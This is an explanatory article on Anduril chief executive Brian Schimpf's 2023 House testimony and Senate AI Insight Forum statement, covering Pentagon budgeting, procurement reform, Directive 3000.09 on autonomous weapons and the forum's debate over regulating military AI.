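# Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf at the Senate's AI Insight Forum on National Security, December 2023

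## Anduril, Pentagon buying and the Senate's AI forums before December 2023

On 6 December 2023 Brian Schimpf, co-founder and chief executive of the American weapons company Anduril Industries, took part in a closed Senate meeting on artificial intelligence and national security. It was the last of nine AI Insight Forums, at which senators questioned invited experts outside the usual committee hearings. In a written statement, Schimpf also asked Congress to speed up the military's use of AI and to regulate how people use such systems rather than how engineers develop them. These requests are hard to judge without knowing how Anduril makes money and how the Pentagon spends its budget.

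### Anduril and its commercial interest

Anduril was founded in 2017. In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, his prepared testimony to a House subcommittee that September, Schimpf (2023) said that the company starts with software and builds hardware to carry it, while older defense contractors do the reverse. Lattice, the software platform under all of Anduril's products, combines data from Anduril's and other makers' sensors into one live picture of an area, which users consult to decide how to respond. It also lets autonomous machines share data and work together. Schimpf gave the example of drones that people pilot and monitor by hand, which need crews of a dozen. He argued that AI could reverse that equation, presumably meaning that one person could oversee many aircraft.

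Under a cost-type contract, the government reimburses a contractor's development costs and usually adds a fee, so the contractor earns something even if the weapon never enters service. Schimpf said that Anduril preferred to develop products "on our own dime" and sell them finished. He presented this as a benefit to the taxpayer, which is fair because the company carries the risk of failure. But Anduril also spends the money before the Pentagon has bought anything. It can earn that money back through production contracts, meaning orders in quantity, but not through a small research award or a trial purchase of a few units. Schimpf's case for faster fielding (putting systems into the hands of military units for real use) is therefore also a case for increasing his company's revenue.

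### How the Pentagon buys a system

In 2023 the Pentagon had one process for requirements, a second for allocating money and a third for managing the programs that develop and buy equipment. If the Navy wanted a new underwater drone, for example, it first had to set out what its forces could not do and what a new system would have to do about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the second process, called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), traces it to a system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara established in 1961. PPBE follows a fixed calendar, and work on a fiscal year's budget typically begins more than two years before the Pentagon spends the money.

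In the first phase, planning, civilian and military officials turn the national strategy into guidance on what to develop and what to give up. The Navy and the other services then each write a five-year spending plan, called a program objective memorandum (POM). This takes a service at least a year, according to the *Interim Report* (2023) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress set up to study the process. The commission also found that the planning guidance had often come out after the services began writing their plans. The Pentagon's total is fixed, so money for the drone has to come out of something else.

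The Secretary of Defense's staff review and change the plans. The comptroller's office turns the first year of the plans into a budget, and the White House budget office makes further changes, often very late. The president's request for the fiscal year beginning 1 October is due in Congress on the first Monday in February. Congress then normally authorizes the program in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, and provides the money in a separate appropriations act.

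Once it has the money, the Navy can sign a production contract. Testers check whether the drone matches its design and works under realistic conditions, and if it passes, the Navy fields it. In practice these steps overlap, because testing starts during development and continues after the first deliveries.

### The valley of death

Many new suppliers fail between a successful prototype and a production contract, a gap that people in the defense business call the valley of death. The budget calendar accounts for much of this gap. Defense One's *Biden Nominees Want to Shake Up Pentagon Weapons Buying Process* (2021) reported that Pentagon planners were working in May 2021 on the program objective memorandum (POM) for fiscal 2023, which would not begin until October 2022. Heidi Shyu, President Biden's nominee to run Pentagon research and engineering, told Congress that the POM was the largest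 roadblock to getting new technology to soldiers quickly.

A company whose prototype passed its trials in the autumn of 2021, just after the services had settled their plan for fiscal 2023, would have to wait for the fiscal 2024 plan. The services would write that plan during 2022, the president would send the resulting budget to Congress in February 2023, and the first money would come on 1 October 2023 if Congress passed its appropriations on time. The company would have to pay its engineers and keep its suppliers for two years without a production order, or three if it missed another cycle.

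Richard Jenkins, chief executive of the unmanned-vessel maker Saildrone, testified beside Schimpf at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in September 2023. In the hearing transcript, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* (2024), Jenkins praised a Navy office that had delivered a contract in 29 days. Saildrone deployed ten vessels at Key West 45 days after the award. But Jenkins saw no clear path from proven technology to large, recurring operations except the Pentagon's budget-planning process, the POM, "which is a 2- to 3-year effort".

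An official who likes a prototype cannot buy a hundred more from the same budget, because Congress appropriates research and procurement money separately and the Pentagon must use each for its intended purpose. The Pentagon can move some funds between programs during the year, but Congress has gradually tightened the limits. Program managers told the Commission on PPBE Reform that they could not take up a new technology mid-year without disrupting money already committed elsewhere. Contract law is less of an obstacle. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Pentagon can give the maker of a successful prototype a production award without a new competition if the original agreement allowed for it. But the award still needs funding, and researchers at George Mason University observed that the traditional process offers few openings to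 fund a purchase even when everyone involved agrees on it.

The obstacle Schimpf complained of was real, and people with no shares in Anduril described it too. Some of them did have ties to the industry. Eric Fanning, one of the budget commissioners, headed the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, and would attend the same Senate forum as Schimpf. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2023 that the department had never turned its newer buying methods into a repeatable way for newcomers to earn steady revenue. The board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) reaffirmed that conclusion.

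The commission itself wanted to keep much of the slow process because it makes officials weigh costs over several years, hear from many parts of the department and arrive at a budget they can defend before Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* cites other defenders, who point out that the Pentagon can already shift funds within a year or send Congress an amended request. A faster budget would also leave other delays in place. In 2026 GAO reported that a major program was expected to take more than 12 years to deliver its first capability, far longer than any budget cycle.

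### What the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required

Checks on the weapon itself cause some of the delay before fielding. The main policy in 2023 for weapons that can act on their own was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

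Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on who picks the target. If an operator chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A drone that finds and attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous, because nobody has selected the individual tanks.

The drone would need high-level approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and all three must agree again. In the first review, they check that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and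 that plans for testing exist. By the second, tests must have assessed how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Both reviews include a legal review. If an approved weapon is substantially changed, it must go through the whole procedure again.

The directive's exceptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones against incoming attacks, as long as they fire at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it seems not to apply to Lattice when Lattice only gathers and displays sensor data.

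Even weapons exempt from senior review must be tested. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander set, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. Later software changes require further tests to make sure that critical safety features have not been weakened. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon's autonomy quickly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) states that American policy did not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to control them by hand, contrary to frequent news reports. The directive asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that judgment can come well before the shot. A commander who understands a weapon's limits and decides when, where and why to release it may satisfy the rule, even if nobody approves each strike. The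 primer also reports that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory in May 2023.

The Pentagon has deliberately left open how much judgment is "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper argued that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. In a Department of Defense news article, a Pentagon official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", which lends the complaint some support. The directive's legal standing also mattered to anyone asking Congress to regulate military AI, because it was department policy that the Pentagon could rewrite without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers later required notice of changes and waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

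### Why the Senate chose closed forums

Congress was still working out how to approach AI in June 2023, when Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, announced aims for AI policy and promised a series of forums. Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running log for the news site Tech Policy Press, that Schumer chose forums because he considered the "traditional approach of committee hearings" insufficient. He hosted the series with the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the AI Working Group.

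Part of the reason, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later explained, was that AI did not fit neatly under any single Senate committee and experts in different parts of the field seldom talked to one another. A hearing does little to bring committees or experts together. At the House hearing in September, members each had about five minutes to question three executives, and the answers went into a public transcript. At the forums, the senators moderated and wanted the guests to challenge each other candidly in private.

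The group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last one classified. The forums ran from 13 September to 6 December. After a general opening session, they covered innovation; the workforce; high-impact uses of AI; elections; privacy and liability; transparency and copyright; the risks of AI; and, last, national security. More than 150 experts took part, and the hosts invited every senator.

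In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the first guests that they were beginning to build a foundation for AI policy that both parties could pass. He promised balance and named labor and civil rights groups among the skeptics he wanted to hear. Miller counted thirteen guests from labor unions among the 127 at the first seven forums.

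The forums had no legislative power. Schumer expected senators to listen and learn there, after which the committees would "lead the way" on legislation. The working group drew on the discussions for its Senate AI roadmap of May 2024, a list of non-binding recommendations to those committees. It also published the guests' written statements but no transcripts, so outsiders have to rely on what participants told reporters afterwards about the discussions.

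## September 2023: Schimpf asks the House for large purchases of autonomous systems

On 20 September 2023, eleven weeks before the Senate forum, Schimpf testified in public to the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. He said the Pentagon should place large orders for cheap autonomous systems and have companies compete for them with finished products. Anduril had published most of this argument the year before.

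### Anduril's 2022 paper

The paper, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", took its title from the Second World War, when the United States set out to arm its allies. Anduril put much of the blame for slow weapons programs on PPBE, McNamara's budgeting system. Rodriguez (2022), in *Defense contracting is broken. Here's how to fix it*, summarized this history for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Before McNamara, several teams worked on the same military problem using different methods. His reforms cut the duplication, which left one major contract per project and, in Anduril's view, removed the pressure to work fast. After the Cold War, the Pentagon urged contractors to merge, and the number of companies fell from dozens to five large ones.

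Anduril's executive chairman made the same case in a short article, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022). He complained that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts had only one bidder. He also wrote that defense companies spent 1 to 4 percent of revenue on their own research, compared with 10 to 20 percent at large technology companies. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out the research that the government pays defense contractors to do.

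The blog Acquisition Talk, which covers defense buying, outlined the paper's recommendations in *Anduril releases mission document*. In his testimony, Schimpf repeated three of the paper's rules for competitions almost word for word, but left out its request to let contractors keep more rights over software and data in small programs. The blog mainly criticized Anduril for attacking McNamara's budgeting without proposing larger pots of money that managers could move between projects. Schimpf came closer to proposing this in 2023, though only when a congressman pressed him.

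### The case for buying in quantity

Schimpf told the subcommittee that American military power relied too heavily on small numbers of "exquisite" systems, the defense industry's term for weapons that are very capable, expensive and slow to build. He warned that an enemy might be tempted to attack them before American industry could mobilize. He wanted to add smaller autonomous systems that manufacturers could produce at scale within 18 to 24 months. He argued that building large numbers of them in advance and stationing them within reach would make China's leaders hesitate.

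He also argued that the government could innovate simply by buying a lot. Companies and their investors spend money on a technology when they expect someone to order it, so a large order draws in more competitors, who must then improve their products and cut their prices. Schimpf gave the example of the Air Force's plan for uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. He said that once the Air Force secretary began talking about how to operate one or two thousand of them, venture investors could see where they might earn a return. He said a true market could exist for sensors, satellite constellations, underwater drones, air defenses and precision munitions, though never for aircraft carriers.

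The figure of 18 to 24 months was Anduril's own, and Schimpf offered no production record to support it. He also quoted Christian Brose, who had called for "large quantities of smaller, lower cost, more autonomous, consumable things" at an earlier hearing. Schimpf's footnote identified Brose only as an author. By December 2024, Brose was Anduril's chief strategy officer and addressed another House committee in that role (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*), so the quotation is weak outside support.

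Under questioning, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Schimpf defended the large contractors against the charge that they could not produce enough. He said the limit often lay with small suppliers two or three layers below them. This complicates his argument for large purchases, because a bigger order for drones does little good if suppliers cannot make enough motors. Schimpf therefore asked Congress to invest in suppliers directly and praised federal support for American battery factories. In his written statement he had ruled out "centralized industrial policy", but at the hearing he said a proactive industrial policy for defense was critical.

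The subcommittee's chairman, the Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, pointed out that the United States already made a weapon suited to a war against China's larger fleet, Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Schimpf agreed that the Pentagon should buy more of the missiles and said autonomous systems could help find their targets. He accepted that old and new weapons would sometimes compete for the same scarce parts, and said the answer was to increase capacity.

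### How the competitions would work

In much of defense contracting, bidders submit written proposals and officials choose the most convincing plan. Schimpf wanted "bake-offs" in which working products competed to solve a pressing operational problem. If a base needed protection from small drones, every bidder would take its equipment to a test range and try to bring down drones there. A good proposal would no longer be enough to win, and a company would need enough money to develop a product before anyone had ordered it, which suits Anduril better than a small firm without rich investors.

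The winner of a contest should immediately get a substantial production contract. Otherwise, even the winning product ends up in the "valley of death" between development and production. Schimpf asked for officials with the power to run these contests and move resources quickly to the winners. In practice, someone would have to set aside the production money before the contest began. That is hard on the budget calendar, because nobody yet knows which product will win or what it will cost.

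Schimpf wanted the Pentagon to reopen large programs to new bidders often. He told Gallagher that when one company holds a missile program for 10, 20 or 30 years, a newcomer has little incentive to develop something better. Frequent contests would encourage the losers to keep working and the winner to keep improving.

Finally, Schimpf says Congress should judge the Pentagon by how many competitions led to useful equipment and how quickly the equipment arrived, rather than by the money spent or the projects started. This is sensible, because the current system can fund hundreds of pilot projects and field few of them. Someone would still have to decide what counts as useful, since a drone can reach a unit on time and then fail when an enemy jams its radio.

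### The programs Schimpf praised

Schimpf said Congress had largely solved the "front door" problem, since a new company could now get research or prototype money more easily than ever. He praised several measures to help with the harder step of moving from prototype to production.

Congress created one of them, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), in the defense law for fiscal 2022. The Pentagon funds production of projects it picks competitively, so a small company with a finished product can fill a first real order without waiting for a place in the regular budget. A pilot program in the appropriations law for fiscal 2021 lets the Pentagon pay for the development, purchase and upkeep of selected software programs from a single account. The money usually comes from separate accounts, which suits software badly because engineers keep changing it long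 after they deliver it.

Section 851 of the House's defense bill for fiscal 2024 came closest to Schimpf's model. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2023) described it as a pilot program of competitions to buy and field "attritable" systems (cheap enough to lose in action) for urgent military needs. The House wanted the competitions to recur so that companies would keep producing and improving their systems. The Senate's bill had no such provision, and negotiators left Section 851 out of the final law in December 2023. Their report, which the contracting website Wifcon reproduces in *Legislative Proposals Not Adopted*, gives no reason.

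### Why the Pentagon did not use the powers it had

The ranking Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, asked Schimpf for his top recommendation. Schimpf said the main limitation was "actually buying and fielding these technologies". Gallagher said every such discussion ended with the advice that the Pentagon should make bigger bets on fewer technologies. He wondered why it had not done so when Congress had already given it the authority, whether it lacked money or was afraid of risk, and whether Congress would have to force it. Otherwise, he said, its small research awards were just "participation trophies".

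Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, raised the example of Replicator, an initiative the Pentagon had announced in August 2023 to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Ryan could not see where the money would come from. Schimpf answered that the Pentagon allocated its funds years in advance and could move very little of them at the speed and scale required. When it did have money for new technology, it typically spread it across "40 different investments", each of which paid for a small experiment. He asked Congress for flexible funding tied to quick results, and for pressure on the department to concentrate its spending on fewer projects. He liked a House appropriations proposal for commercial products that the Pentagon could deploy in 12 to 24 months.

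This answers part of Gallagher's question, because a production award needs funding as well as legal authority. But Schimpf did not name any of the 40 investments or say whether officials were also too cautious. Richard Jenkins of Saildrone was more willing to blame the bureaucracy, describing a "frozen middle" in the Pentagon where a contract could get stuck even after someone had asked for the service.

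Anduril was already talking about concentrated spending. In a podcast that January, Acquisition Talk's *The next generation of defense primes with Matt Steckman and Trae Stephens* (2023), one of its executives praised Australia's government for "concentration of budget", which helped a technology reach scale quickly.

Near the end, Gallagher asked what Congress or the Pentagon would have to do. Schimpf suggested that Congress "tie appropriations to success of fielding", rather than accept a plan to field something in five years. He did not explain how this would work when the Pentagon needs the money before it can field anything. Congress could release the money in stages or cut programs that kept missing their dates. Either would discourage endless experiments, but it would also give officials a reason to field equipment before testers had finished their work.

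### The objections from Saildrone and Lockheed Martin

Jenkins supported much of Schimpf's case. He agreed that the Pentagon divided large sums among too many programs, and complained that officials would deliberate for 8 to 12 months and then want delivery the next day. But he worried about buying a lot of hardware quickly. He asked whether it was "truly proven" and whether it would be out of date within a year. Saildrone's vessels had sailed a million miles, he said, and the company was still learning every day. If the government had ordered five new platforms from Saildrone five years earlier, the company would have delivered the wrong thing.

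A bake-off only partly answers this objection. It exposes a product that does not work at all, but a trial of a few weeks will not show how a hull holds up after a year in salt water. Jenkins thought forces needed one or two years of continuous operation to learn how to use such systems against an enemy. His company usually kept its vessels and sold the Navy the data they collected, so the Navy could try them without a large purchase. That arrangement benefits Saildrone's business, and it makes less sense for a munition that the military uses once.

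James Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, wanted the industry to agree on common technical standards first. He compared defense with mobile phones, where companies had begun the century with three rival standards and later settled on one. He warned that three or four separate approaches to AI or to command and control would not produce an effective outcome. Lattice is one such approach, so Anduril, like Lockheed, has a stake in who writes the standard. Anduril had taken a similar position in its 2022 paper, which said that the government should demand open interfaces to avoid dependence on one supplier's technology.

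Taiclet's other request conflicts more directly with Schimpf's rules. He wanted the government to make a commitment of five to ten years so that missile production could expand. He said many of Lockheed's suppliers did about 80 percent of their business with commercial customers, and would expand to serve airlines instead if airlines offered steadier orders than the Pentagon did.

### Can large bets survive constant competition?

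Schimpf wanted winners to move into "predictable production" and also wanted the Pentagon to reopen their programs frequently. These aims conflict. If a company spends $60 million on a factory that makes 3,000 drones a year and can count on only two years of orders, it has to recover $10,000 of that cost from each drone. With six years of orders, it has to recover only about $3,300. A company that may lose its program in two years will charge more or build a smaller factory.

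If a long contract gives one company all the orders for six years, however, its rivals may leave the business, and the next contest will have a single bidder. Anduril complained of this problem in 2022.

The Pentagon could ease the conflict by buying fewer kinds of equipment, but each from several companies. If it cut 40 projects to four and chose three suppliers for each, all twelve companies might get orders large enough to justify building a factory. Each round of competition would need a guaranteed minimum order, and common interfaces would let a new winner's drones work with those already in service. Schimpf did not say how many winners he had in mind or how often they should have to compete again.

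The right interval probably depends on the product. A maker of small drones can adapt commercial parts and change its design within months, while a missile maker depends on very few suppliers for specialized rocket motors. Later plans treat drones and missiles differently. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon launches $1B program to build industrial base for U.S. attack drones* (2025), up to 25 companies would compete in the first of four rounds of a Pentagon drone program, and up to 12 would share orders for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. For 13 munitions, the fiscal 2027 defense bill described in the House Armed Services Committee's *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* would allow the multi-year purchases that Taiclet had asked for.

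## 6 December 2023: the written statement and the discussion at the forum

Schimpf's written statement to the Senate was much more general than his House testimony. He asked Congress to speed up the military's use of AI, to regulate how AI is used rather than how it is developed, and to include users, testers and industry in writing the rules. He did not name any contract type, budget or procurement rule that he wanted to change. Press accounts of the session quote other participants, not Schimpf, so they don't show what he said aloud.

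### The participants

The hosts set aside two hours for 21 participants, which left less than six minutes each even if no senator spoke. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists eight people from technology and defense companies, including Anduril, Palantir, Shield AI, Scale AI and Microsoft, as well as a venture investor and the head of the aerospace trade association. Most of the others were former officials, retired officers or think-tank researchers. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice represented civil liberties groups. Matthew Biggs, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers (IFPTE), was the only labor witness.

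Miller called the session perhaps the least balanced of the nine. The official affiliations also did not show some commercial interests. The Senate listed Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, under a think tank she had co-founded, while Miller also named her consulting firm, WestExec Advisors. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, attended as chair of a nonprofit, but he disclosed in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security* that he had invested in many companies that make AI models.

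### Learning by fielding

Schimpf wanted the military to field AI at scale because people learn to use it well by using it. Several participants less connected to Anduril agreed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, had set up and led two Pentagon organizations that fielded AI. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, concluded from the war in Ukraine that the side that adapts fastest, partly by updating software already in the field, stands to gain an advantage. Scott Philips, chief technology officer of the defense software company Vannevar Labs, opposed keeping AI in the laboratory until researchers had thoroughly evaluated it. Philips (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Scott Philips*, argued that accuracy scores on test data reveal little about how a system will perform as part of a complicated military operation.

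Large numbers help to expose rare faults. If a drone misidentifies its target once in a thousand flights, 50 trial flights have only about a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem, while 3,000 flights have about a 95 percent chance. This is a reason to fly the drones many times, but they do not need to carry live weapons, and if they are armed when the fault appears, somebody may be killed.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, proposed a more cautious way to learn. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Karp (2023) asked Congress to fund "field-to-learn" experiments that would put AI, its developers and its users into realistic scenarios. Philips suggested testing AI in intelligence and information work, where mistakes would not cause a weapon to fire. Both ideas preserve most of the benefit that Schimpf described without requiring the Pentagon to buy in bulk first.

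Engineers learn from systems in the field only if the military shares what it learns with them. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon. He said in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* that staffing and funding rules made it far too hard for commanders in the field to spend time advising developers, and that the system also discouraged them from handing over data.

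Schimpf added that his proposal was "not a call for fielding unproven systems". This leaves open how much evidence makes a system proven, and his fellow executives disagreed about whether the Pentagon could supply that evidence. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, thought it could not. In *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023), he wrote that testing was standard for nearly all military equipment but "does not yet exist for AI". That claim is too broad for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 already required realistic tests of them. It fits unarmed software better, including the language-model product that Scale had put on a classified government network. Wang wanted a law requiring tests before deployment, with stricter tests for riskier uses, and $100 million to pay for testing. Scale sold AI testing, so it stood to gain from both.

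Teresa Carlson of the venture capital firm General Catalyst had a commercial reason for caution, fearing that hastily deployed AI would make enough mistakes to slow its adoption across society (Carlson, 2023, *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*). Shanahan believed the military could move quickly and still test at every stage, from design to use in the field. He also warned that the United States and China might push each other into deploying unsafe systems, and recommended that the two countries hold talks.

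Anduril's later record shows why the meaning of "unproven" matters. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, reported crashing drones, failing undersea vehicles and mishaps in tests. The company defended these as trial and error. Crashing a drone on a test range is a low-risk way to find a fault, but the same crash in a unit that depends on the drone suggests that it was fielded too early.

### Regulating use rather than development

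Schimpf next recommended regulating the use of military AI but not its development. His examples were anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar signals, and shipboard defenses, which can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it faster than a sailor could react. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. In *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security* (2023), Brandon Tseng, president of the drone company Shield AI, added a Tomahawk missile of the 1980s that could search for Soviet ships and attack them. He called it arguably the first fully autonomous weapon in service.

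Much of the danger of weapons like these comes from where and when people use them. A missile that seeks radar signals may be a good choice against an air-defense battery in the desert but a terrible one near a civilian airport, which has its own radars. A captain might let the ship's guns fire automatically during an attack on the open sea, but not while airliners are passing overhead. A ban on the technology would prevent sensible uses as well as reckless ones.

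But these examples are easy because a military radar or an incoming missile is fairly distinctive, and the Pentagon's directive already exempted many shipboard defenses from its senior review. A drone that has to tell a soldier from a farmer is much harder to control through rules about use. Its commander can't decide where to release it without knowing how often it confuses the two, which has to be measured in tests during development.

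Mandatory testing therefore regulates development as well. If a drone must break off an attack it cannot finish within its limits, engineers will have to build that function. Tseng himself cited the directive's requirement that weapons "be designed to" leave room for human judgment, and the first senior review came before formal development. Schimpf's distinction makes more sense in a narrower form. Congress could set standards for the finished weapon and limits on its use without licensing AI research or banning particular algorithms.

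Former senator Rob Portman, who had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus, took a similar position. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023), he argued that AI has too many uses for a single regulator, so Congress should address the harms of each use separately. He also argued that anyone who wanted a new regulatory power should first show why the existing ones were not enough.

Schmidt wanted something stricter for the most capable general models. He proposed thresholds at which developers would stop and consider how to handle a dangerous new ability. Many AI models are free to download, and Schmidt thought a sophisticated attacker could easily remove their safeguards. Rules about use will not restrain someone who already intends to break the law, so there is good reason to regulate the development of some AI. This applies less to the weapons Schimpf was writing about, since a missile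 stays in an arsenal whose owner can control its use.

Schimpf also said that smart weapons reduce civilian casualties. Portman made a similar claim about AI targeting, and Karp wrote more carefully that better battlefield information could potentially limit civilian harm. Neither Portman nor Karp offered figures. The claim is plausible for a single strike on a correctly chosen target, since an accurate weapon can destroy it with a smaller explosion. But accuracy doesn't protect civilians when the wrong target is chosen, and total casualties also depend on how often commanders attack. If an air force kills two civilians per strike in 100 strikes, 200 people die. If better weapons halve that rate and commanders then order 300 strikes, 300 people die. To support the claim, Schimpf would have needed evidence about whole campaigns as well as accuracy.

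### The exemptions for national security

The civil liberties groups agreed that rules should depend on how agencies use AI, but objected that national security agencies had escaped those rules. *Statement of Faiza Patel* (2023) explained that a 2022 law on government AI exempted the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Pentagon from listing its uses of AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept those exclusions, added one for "national security systems" and left the treatment of those systems to a later memorandum. *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023) called this a "two-tiered approach". Toomey would have allowed exceptions only for particular uses, with a strict and public justification, and noted that the Pentagon's own toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary.

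Patel's account of facial recognition at the FBI shows a weakness in regulating only how a system is used. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the FBI had tested how often its system found a person who was in the database, but not how often it produced a false match. The FBI reasoned that the system generated only leads for agents to check, so there could be no false positives. It used a rule about how agents should treat the results as an excuse for not testing for false matches. A military office could make the same argument about software that only suggests targets.

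Most of Toomey's and Patel's examples concerned surveillance, border searches and other programs that affect people in the United States, and they said little about weapons. Their objection therefore applies more directly to Tseng than to Schimpf, whose three recommendations did not include a waiver. Tseng asked Congress for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI and praised the exemptions in Biden's order. He seems to have wanted relief from rules written for consumer products, not from the Pentagon's own, since he also insisted that companies validate weapons with the utmost certainty.

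### Who writes the rules, and who answers for mistakes

Schimpf's last recommendation was to include users, testers and industry in making the rules. Users know the conditions they will have to operate a system in, testers know how it fails, and companies know what they can build and at what cost. Philips gave an example of what companies fear from rules written without them. Vannevar submitted a proposal for AI software in June 2022, and the Pentagon selected it in February 2023 but had not signed a contract by that December. Philips did not expect the product to reach the Pentagon's classified network before 2027, and asked Congress to think hard before adding more steps for AI.

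Companies also have an interest in the resulting rules. A drone maker might recommend a sensor standard that its rivals could not meet, or a lower one if its own sensor was poor. Testers can correct for this if they are independent and know enough to challenge the manufacturer. In *Statement of Matthew Biggs*, Biggs doubted that the government would keep such people. He said that the Pentagon had outsourced so many core skills that it struggled to oversee its contractors, and that the lost expertise never came back. He wanted federal workers involved from design to validation, partly because companies would put profit first. His union also had jobs to protect. In his main example, the Army Corps of Engineers was moving the operation of hydroelectric dams to a central location over the union's objections.

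Patel reported that civil rights and privacy staff at the Department of Homeland Security reviewed its AI tools, but that the department had traditionally overruled them easily when they got in the way of operations. She wanted an independent body to oversee how AI affects privacy and civil liberties.

Schimpf held commanders, operators and contractors all accountable for what AI systems do. Schmidt agreed with the general principle and wrote that the laws of war must continue to allow people to be held responsible. The difficulty is deciding who is accountable for what. Suppose a drone mistakes a fuel truck bound for a hospital for a military one and destroys it. The commander released the drone in an approved area, the operator saw no warning, and the contractor's software had passed every test. All three are accountable under Schimpf's scheme, but each has a reasonable defense.

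Shared accountability can work if each person is given a definite duty before the attack. A contractor could be responsible for disclosing known failure rates, a commander for choosing a time and place suited to those rates, and an operator for calling off the attack when something looks wrong. The officials who accepted the tests would also need a duty. Investigators would need records of what the drone detected and what the operator saw to tell which of these people had failed.

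### What other participants asked Congress to pay for

Karp was far more specific than Schimpf about money. He said that the president's 2024 request for the Pentagon set aside $1.8 billion for AI out of $842 billion, or about 0.2 percent, and asked Congress to raise the share to 1 percent. That would be $8.42 billion, almost five times as much. He also wanted Congress to make the Pentagon buy commercial AI where it was available and buy software from companies whose main expertise, like Palantir's, was software.

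A fixed percentage is hard to enforce because officials can meet it by relabeling what they already buy. The participants did not agree on the starting point. Tseng said that the Pentagon claimed to be spending $4 billion on AI, but that he could find almost no regularly budgeted programs that relied on AI to deter an enemy. Shanahan supported a substantial increase, but said the services should have to show that their requests matched the national defense strategy.

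Allen's proposals were the closest to those Schimpf had made to the House in September. He wanted the Pentagon to choose a few important uses for AI and fund a program for each, starting with cheap autonomous systems like those Replicator was meant to deliver. He also wanted to relax the divisions between types of funding that kept field commanders from supporting development. A senator could have turned either idea into a bill more easily than Schimpf's general request to field AI at scale.

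### The discussion and Schumer's three points

In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) asked how the Pentagon could obtain the most advanced AI and how the government could encourage startups to work on defense. The only risk he put on the agenda was that adversaries might get ahead. He questioned Schmidt first, according to Miller, and Schmidt and most industry representatives called for more government funding. Technology companies wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer. Flournoy recalled a long discussion of staffing, including AI training, faster security clearances and a possible academy for digital workers.

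Miller found that the group did not talk much about whether the government should spend more on military AI, or about the dangers of doing so. But Biggs objected when executives asked for "big bets on AI". He told Miller that he had reminded them they were discussing billions of dollars of taxpayers' money, and said, "There has to be strict oversight of the way that money is expended." Flournoy said that responsible use was a condition for everything they discussed and that "nobody's talking about adopting [AI] willy nilly". Toomey and Patel later wrote, in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, that the vast majority of the executives and former officials had called for rapid adoption.

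At the end of the session, Schumer named three points of consensus (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023). The first was that American leadership in AI gives the country an advantage in national security. The second was that the government must invest heavily in the defense AI industry to keep that advantage, including in research, development and procurement. The third was that any effort to use AI for national security must take competition with China into account, because only China can compete with the United States in AI.

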